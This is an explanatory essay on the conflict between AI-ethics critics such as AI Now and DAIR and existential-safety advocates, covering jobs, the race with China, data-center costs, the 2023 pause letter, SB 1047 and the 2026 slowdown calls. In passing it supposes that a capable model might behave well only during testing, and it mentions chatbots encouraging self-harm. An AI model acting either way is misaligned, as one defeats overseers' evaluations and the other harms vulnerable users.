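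It is hard to say how much of the fall in labor's share of national income is due to AI. In a November speech reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said the decline began in 2001, two decades before ChatGPT, and became particularly steep over the past year. Part of the decline comes from changes in how statisticians divide income between labor and capital. Barr said research points to labor-saving technology, industries with fewer competitors and weaker bargaining power as causes of the rest. AI Now's proposals on mergers and unions address competition and bargaining power, so the case for them does not depend on AI having caused the decline.

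The critics have weaker evidence on jobs. Barr said there had been "relatively little displacement" so far, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), though he saw signs that AI was replacing some younger, less experienced workers. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, and employers cut a net 6,000 jobs, HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The bank also estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend. The comparison is rough because a company may blame AI for layoffs it would have made anyway, and construction jobs end when the building is finished.

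Barr thinks much depends on competition. If AI companies keep competing, AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity" that helps small businesses. If a few companies win, most of the gains could go to their owners. Barr said competition has kept access fairly broad so far (IANS, 2026, *US: Fed's Barr warns AI could widen wealth gap*). Anthropic's pricing is consistent with this, since it charges less for Fable 5.2 than it did for Fable 5.1. AI Now's figure for the weight of seven technology companies in the S&P 500 measures what investors think those companies are worth, not their share of sales or their power to raise prices.

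Concentrated ownership is easier to document. The richest tenth of American households hold nearly three-quarters of the country's wealth and the bottom half about 2 percent, according to Federal Reserve survey figures cited by EconoTimes. Households between the middle and the top tenth own 17 percent of publicly traded stocks by value. If AI's gains come mostly as profits, a typical family will get little of them without higher wages, lower prices or redistributive taxes. Economists could learn more by comparing industries that adopt AI early with similar ones that adopt it later. If labor's share of income falls faster among the early adopters, especially where workers have few employers to choose from, the critics will have a much stronger case.

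### Whether the race with China is real

The race narrative could be true even if companies use it to lobby. AI Now's evidence from the antitrust and privacy fights covers how companies used the narrative, not how good Chinese AI is.

Chinese AI is good, though its best models are some months behind the strongest American ones. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November, so anyone can download and run it. Raschka (2026) reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that by early December the model led all open-weight models on an independent index. This supports the White House's worry that other countries will build on Chinese AI. It also complicates the critics' account of concentration, because a strong model that anyone can download limits what American companies can charge.

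How China got so close is in dispute. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

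If the American official is right, the race narrative is weaker, because faster progress in the US also gives Chinese companies better models to learn from. Speed would then add less to the US lead than its advocates suppose, and a slower US would leave China with less to copy. If distillation is only a minor factor, Chinese companies could keep advancing during an American pause, and the US might lose its lead if the pause were long. In both cases, the advisory is a better argument for guarding access to American models than for subsidizing data centers.

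Distillation also complicates the critics' case. The AI Now Institute pointed to R1, a model DeepSeek released in early 2025, as evidence that a company could match leading American models without their enormous scale. But if DeepSeek trained R1 partly on the outputs of those models, some of its savings depended on American spending.

The export controls that hurt Nvidia are probably the best evidence that officials sincerely believe in the race. The controls have also affected Anthropic. According to 新智元, they interrupted the July test of Fable 5 on the Remote Labor Index after 218 of the 240 projects.

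In September, after leaders of AI companies called for a slower pace, President Trump answered that the US was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins," as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. Even if sincere, an answer that general is convenient, because it could be used against almost any rule. It would be more useful to ask how much each rule would slow development of the best American models and whether China would gain. A ban on software that reads workers' emotions would hardly slow that development. The race narrative has the most force against critics on a national moratorium on data centers, which could slow it a great deal.

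Regular tests of American and Chinese models on unpublished tasks would show whether the gap is closing. But the race narrative depends heavily on the value of a six-month lead, which these tests would not measure.

### Who bears the costs and risks

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, by CNBC's count. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. Data centers were already controversial in most of these places, so the results do not show how the whole country would vote.

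In the five national polls that Hendrix compares, between 55 and 77 percent of respondents said AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. Differences in wording probably explain some of that range. Quinnipiac University, which got 77 percent, asked about stopping or slowing until "safety can be evaluated", while CBS News, which got 55 percent, gave no reason for slowing down. Three of the four polls with results by party found that most Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. None of the questions mentioned China, jobs or growth, so the polls don't show what people would give up for a slower pace.

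The worry about electricity is well founded. Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours worldwide in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expects this to double to about 1,000 by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for roughly three-quarters of the increase. The agency also says that planned projects in places such as Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what their grids can support, and that some will never open. If they don't, other customers could end up paying, as AI Now warned. Customers could also pay more if the data centers open, depending on how regulators divide the cost of new supply.

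The financial risk extends to people who live nowhere near a data center. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In circular financing, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company, which then uses the money to buy the chip maker's products. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses both an investment and a customer. The Bank warned that trouble in one part of the financial system is becoming more likely to spread to others.

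The Bank of England estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). These companies' debts and other commitments, some of them off their balance sheets, exceed $4 trillion. The Bank also thinks that so much borrowing may be pushing up interest rates around the world. If so, the boom is already raising borrowing costs for governments and people with mortgages, whether or not it ends in a crash.

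This is good support for AI Now's warning that the companies are becoming too big to fail, and it comes from a central bank that is not a critic of the industry. But the Bank of England described a vulnerability and did not predict a crash. It also said AI investment had supported global growth and British banks had been resilient. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, said AI investment was helping Britain's economy hold up better than expected, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

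Much of the industry's reply is that data centers bring private investment, construction jobs and tax revenue, which a town loses if it turns one away. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centers, collects hundreds of millions of dollars a year in taxes from them and says this keeps homeowners' tax rates down. The argument is weaker where a state has waived the taxes, as Indiana has with its sales tax on electricity. A finished data center also employs few people for its size.

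The balance therefore depends heavily on the terms of each deal. Neighbors could end up better off if a data center pays its full taxes and signs a long contract covering the cost of its power supply, but they bear much of the risk if it gets a fifty-year tax exemption and signs a two-year power contract. Residents often can't find out the terms because developers ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. Publishing the contracts before a vote would settle more local disputes than another national forecast would.

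## Conflict and cooperation with people who fear an AI catastrophe

Existential-safety advocates fear that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. They want to restrain many of the same companies as AI Now and DAIR do, but the two camps have often treated each other as part of the problem. A dispute over a citation made their quarrel very public in March 2023.

### The pause letter

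That month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter. The institute asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than a thousand people signed within days, including Elon Musk. The institute also asked whether to build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", as quoted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the 2021 paper about the costs of ever larger language models, as evidence that AI could pose profound risks.

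Gebru, Bender and two of their co-authors answered in a statement that DAIR published. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking AI-made media to help people recognize it, and noted that they had proposed this themselves. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the good ideas, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. The summary in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations" and calls for regulation that focuses on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

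In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, also objected that "more powerful than GPT4" had no clear meaning and that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute, and Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, that same month.

In comments that the AI Now Institute republished, Myers West said the focus on hypothetical risks distracted from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". The FTC had just warned companies against making false claims about AI, so there was already a regulator to support.

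The letter said that decisions about such systems "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", which is also AI Now's view. On this point the letter was closer to its critics than either side acknowledged. The companies did not carry out the pause that the letter called for.

### Whether talk of extinction advertises AI

In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that more than 350 others also signed, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton.

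Many critics took AI companies' warnings of catastrophe as advertising. A company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and investors may notice the power more than the danger. Bender and Hanna made a similar argument in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, which contrasts research on real harms with "glorified press releases about existential risks". Ball repeated the complaint in autumn 2026 in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calling AI doom a story that the industry had imposed.

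Existential-safety advocates reply that many of the people warning of catastrophe have nothing to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, and the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. The fear is also much older than the AI companies. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be humanity's last invention, provided it stayed under control.

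This is a good answer for Hinton and Coxon but not for Altman. A warning can be both useful publicity and true, so an executive's motives don't settle how dangerous AI is. They do matter for deciding whom to trust on policy, and a fair way to judge them is by whether the executive supports binding rules that would cost the company money.

### Whether it distracts from present harms

Myers West made this complaint repeatedly. In the AI Now Institute's *Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause*, she said people like Altman "position accountability right out into the future", even though faulty predictive policing and racially biased facial recognition already needed attention.

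In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. In three preregistered survey experiments, 10,800 people in the US and Britain read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate harms, or stressed its benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Immediate harms remained the greater worry overall.

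So the public does not seem to have a fixed amount of worry that one danger can use up. But Myers West was talking about regulators and legislators, who have a fixed number of staff and hearings, and a survey in which people read headlines is a poor model of their work. Researchers may also differ from the public. In a keynote speech described in Futurism's *Fear and Loathing*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci told AI researchers that their focus on AGI was crowding out nearer risks. When someone objected that people already knew about problems like chatbot addiction, she answered, "I keep seeing people discuss mass unemployment versus human extinction." That is one person's impression, and a better test would be to count hearings, research grants and enforcement cases before and after the 2023 letters.

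Some writers think the choice between the two camps is false. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, treat the usual picture of two opposed camps as a caricature. An article excerpted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* observes that ethicists and people who work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend) are often solving similar problems. A company that cannot stop its chatbot from encouraging self-harm does not fully control it, which should worry both camps.

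AlgorithmWatch, a European civil-society group, has taken a middle position. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the group takes long-term risks seriously but says that superintelligence and AGI get outsized attention while powerful existing models already need governing.

### Who defines safety

The people who know most about the newest AI systems usually work for the companies that build them, so lawmakers who think the main danger is a future superintelligence may ask the industry to write the rules. Critics expect this to lead to regulatory capture, in which rules serve the companies they should restrain.

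Brennan and colleagues wrote in *Artificial Power* that the promise of AGI makes complaints about wages or electricity bills sound petty and makes lawmakers more likely to defer to technologists. The threat of extinction has the same effects.

In May 2023, for example, Altman proposed that a federal agency license the most capable models. A license can protect the companies that already have one. Fear of catastrophe got OpenAI a hearing in Washington, but Congress never created the agency, and two years later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

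Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the problem to the ideas behind AGI. Their 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, "The TESCREAL bundle", takes its name from seven overlapping movements:

- Transhumanism and Extropianism, whose followers want technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and lifespans.
- Singularitarianism, the expectation that machine intelligence will soon transform the world beyond recognition.
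- Cosmism, in its modern form, a hope that intelligence will spread through space.
- Rationalism, here an online community devoted to better reasoning, much of it concerned with AI.
- Effective Altruism, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers.
- Longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people who might live in the far future.

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, funders and assumptions, and that their ideal of a superior future humanity descends from twentieth-century eugenics. On this account, people racing to build AGI and people warning that it could kill everyone have much in common, because both expect a superintelligence to decide humanity's future. A writer sympathetic to AI safety concedes some of this in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, which says that the same "doomer" writings inspired Altman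 to found OpenAI.

The history explains why certain ideas are common in Silicon Valley, but it can't show that they are wrong. It also fits the existential-safety movement less well as the movement grows, because its advocates now include Catholic bishops and union leaders who don't want to become posthuman.

The paper makes a stronger point about engineering when it argues that nobody can write a complete set of tests for a machine that should do everything. The same point underlies Gebru's preference for small systems. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, makes a similar argument from her background in safety engineering, the discipline used to make nuclear plants and aircraft safe. Safety engineers define where a system will operate, work out how it could fail, and decide in advance how much failure is acceptable.

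For Khlaaf, "safety" has an established meaning that has little to do with extinction scenarios. In an October 2025 interview listed by the AI Now Institute, she warned that generative AI has "high error rates" in uses that demand precision, and that in war such errors can kill. Earlier that year, she and Myers West accused AI companies and AI safety organizations of "safety revisionism". They argued that both had replaced proven methods with vague ones, and that talk of existential risk and an arms race had helped justify putting unreliable models into military systems.

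Existential-safety advocates answer that Khlaaf's methods work best when engineers can predict how a machine will be used and how it will fail. A general-purpose model may do things its makers did not anticipate, and a capable one might behave well only during testing. Both sides have a point. An army or a hospital can demand Khlaaf's kind of evidence before it uses a model for a particular task. But that requirement would not cover a dangerous model that is still inside the company that built it and has not yet been given a task.

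### California's safety bill

In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, gave the companies a chance to support binding rules in California. It required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and protect whistleblowers. The aim was to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

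The Center for AI Safety had organized the extinction statement, and its political arm co-sponsored the bill. OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed the statement, opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The critics' suspicion fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, at least in this case.

Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, written by a supporter of the bill, calls the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's campaign against it confrontational and dishonest. Opponents also released a poll with a slanted question. In a poll using fairer wording that people from both sides had agreed on, Californians favored the bill.

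AI Now also criticized the industry's campaign against the bill, although Myers West had dismissed warnings of an AI catastrophe as "hypothetical" a year earlier. Companies argued that the bill would drive developers away and weaken American leadership, and they had made similar arguments in the fights over antitrust and privacy. People who don't expect an AI catastrophe can still object to companies using those arguments against another law.

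Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. The veto exposed a difference between the bill's sponsors and the critics, who also prefer rules about uses. A year later Newsom signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

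### The 2026 calls to slow down

By September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was himself calling for a slowdown, and fellow company leaders Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the idea. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), Amodei repeated the call at a conference in San Francisco on September 15, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, advised companies to "Run as fast as you can." Nvidia sells chips to nearly every company competing in AI, so it has more to lose from a pause than a company that is already among the leaders.

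The leaders' change of mind did not persuade the critics to trust them, and Kak and Gebru kept calling for outside oversight and legal liability. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposed that a citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, decide how fast development should go. This addresses the worry about rule by experts, but the assembly would still depend on the companies for much of its information and on governments to enforce its decisions.

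On the day of Amodei's speech, the Future of Life Institute held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Several hundred people attended, according to The Next Web's *Sanders and Bannon call for an AI slowdown at the Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs and urged President Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already announced a bill with the same aims. Senator Elizabeth Warren endorsed a pause the next day.

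The program was much broader than the 2023 letter. Curi (2026) reported in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* that the announced speakers included Coxon, actors, an archbishop, Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers, and Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot. The institute was also behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which Curi says calls for avoiding concentrations of power and holding companies accountable. Its listed endorsers include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Public Citizen and Common Cause alongside Pause AI, but not AI Now or DAIR.

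The alliance was less united about China. Casar called for an end to the AI arms race, according to the headline of Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, wanted to cut China off from American chips, which is a way of trying to win the race.

Five weeks later, AI Now held its own event in New York with More Perfect Union, a progressive media organization known for its reporting on labor. The two groups invited the public in *Join the People's AI Assembly in New York City on October 19*, and Khan, Hao and Mayor Mamdani spoke at the event. The partnership suited AI Now's view that workers and voters, rather than reformed executives, would have to restrain the industry.

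Money also divided the camps. According to Gage's post-election guide, *The AI factions* (2026), Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit at the center of one network of safety-minded political groups. Gage calls a separate set of groups "AI Populists", who care more about who controls AI than about what it might become. One of them is Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers and unions launched in June with $5 million (Constantin, *Guardrails Alliance*, 2026). In October a related group, Guardrails Action, warned candidates of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation (Gold, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, 2026).

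Gage lists eleven general-election candidates whom the populist groups targeted, and all eleven lost in November. Most were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than forty House seats, so it is hard to say how much the groups' spending mattered.

On November 14, Mamdani's former campaign manager, now an adviser to Guardrails Alliance, used LessWrong, a site popular with existential-safety advocates, to argue for joining forces. *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (2026), by themayadecline, argues that any rule strong enough to reduce existential risk would also cut AI companies' profits. It concludes that safety advocates should expect resistance from Anthropic as well as OpenAI, and should look for allies among people who already fight corporate power. It also argues that they should care about AI that denies people health benefits or puts chatbots in schools, because such harms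 leave a society less able to withstand a disaster. AI Now's proposed bans on using AI to deny insurance claims or replace public school teachers would fit this program well.

The argument is good political advice but an incomplete guide to policy. A rule can cost companies a great deal and do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Safety advocates who assume that every company will always be an enemy may also turn down a useful concession.

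Leicht argues in *The Flood* that something like this has already happened. Safety groups rejected a draft federal law that offered real safety gains in return for overriding many state AI laws, and called it industry capture. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Representative Trahan that did not discuss the draft's safety provisions. Leicht regrets this, but AI Now's allies, who had fought to protect state laws a year earlier, would probably see it as progress.

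### Where the camps want the same rules

Both camps now oppose broad federal limits on state AI laws and want companies held responsible for the harm they cause. They also agree that companies should test models before release. After reporters showed in 2025 that people could get weapons instructions from ChatGPT, AI Now called for "robust pre-deployment testing", which existential-safety advocates had wanted for years.

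The critics and the people who fear a catastrophe differ about what a rule should cover. A pause on the most advanced models would still let an insurer use an old one to reject claims, while AI Now's proposed bans on particular uses would not stop anyone from building a superintelligence. A coalition can ask for both, but if it has to give one up in a negotiation, the two camps will not agree on which.

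Cooperation looks easier on data centers, since a moratorium appeals both to the industry's civil-society critics and to people who fear an AI catastrophe, but the two groups have different goals. If a developer moved a project abroad, the neighbors would be spared the noise and higher bills, while the risk of a catastrophe would be about the same.

The hardest disagreement may be over competition. AI Now wants to separate the largest cloud companies from the AI startups they fund. Some existential-safety advocates would rather have only a few developers, because a small number is easier to inspect. They also tend to oppose releasing powerful models for anyone to download, even though such models weaken the largest companies' hold on the market. If the leading companies agreed to slow down, they could violate the antitrust laws that the critics want to strengthen.
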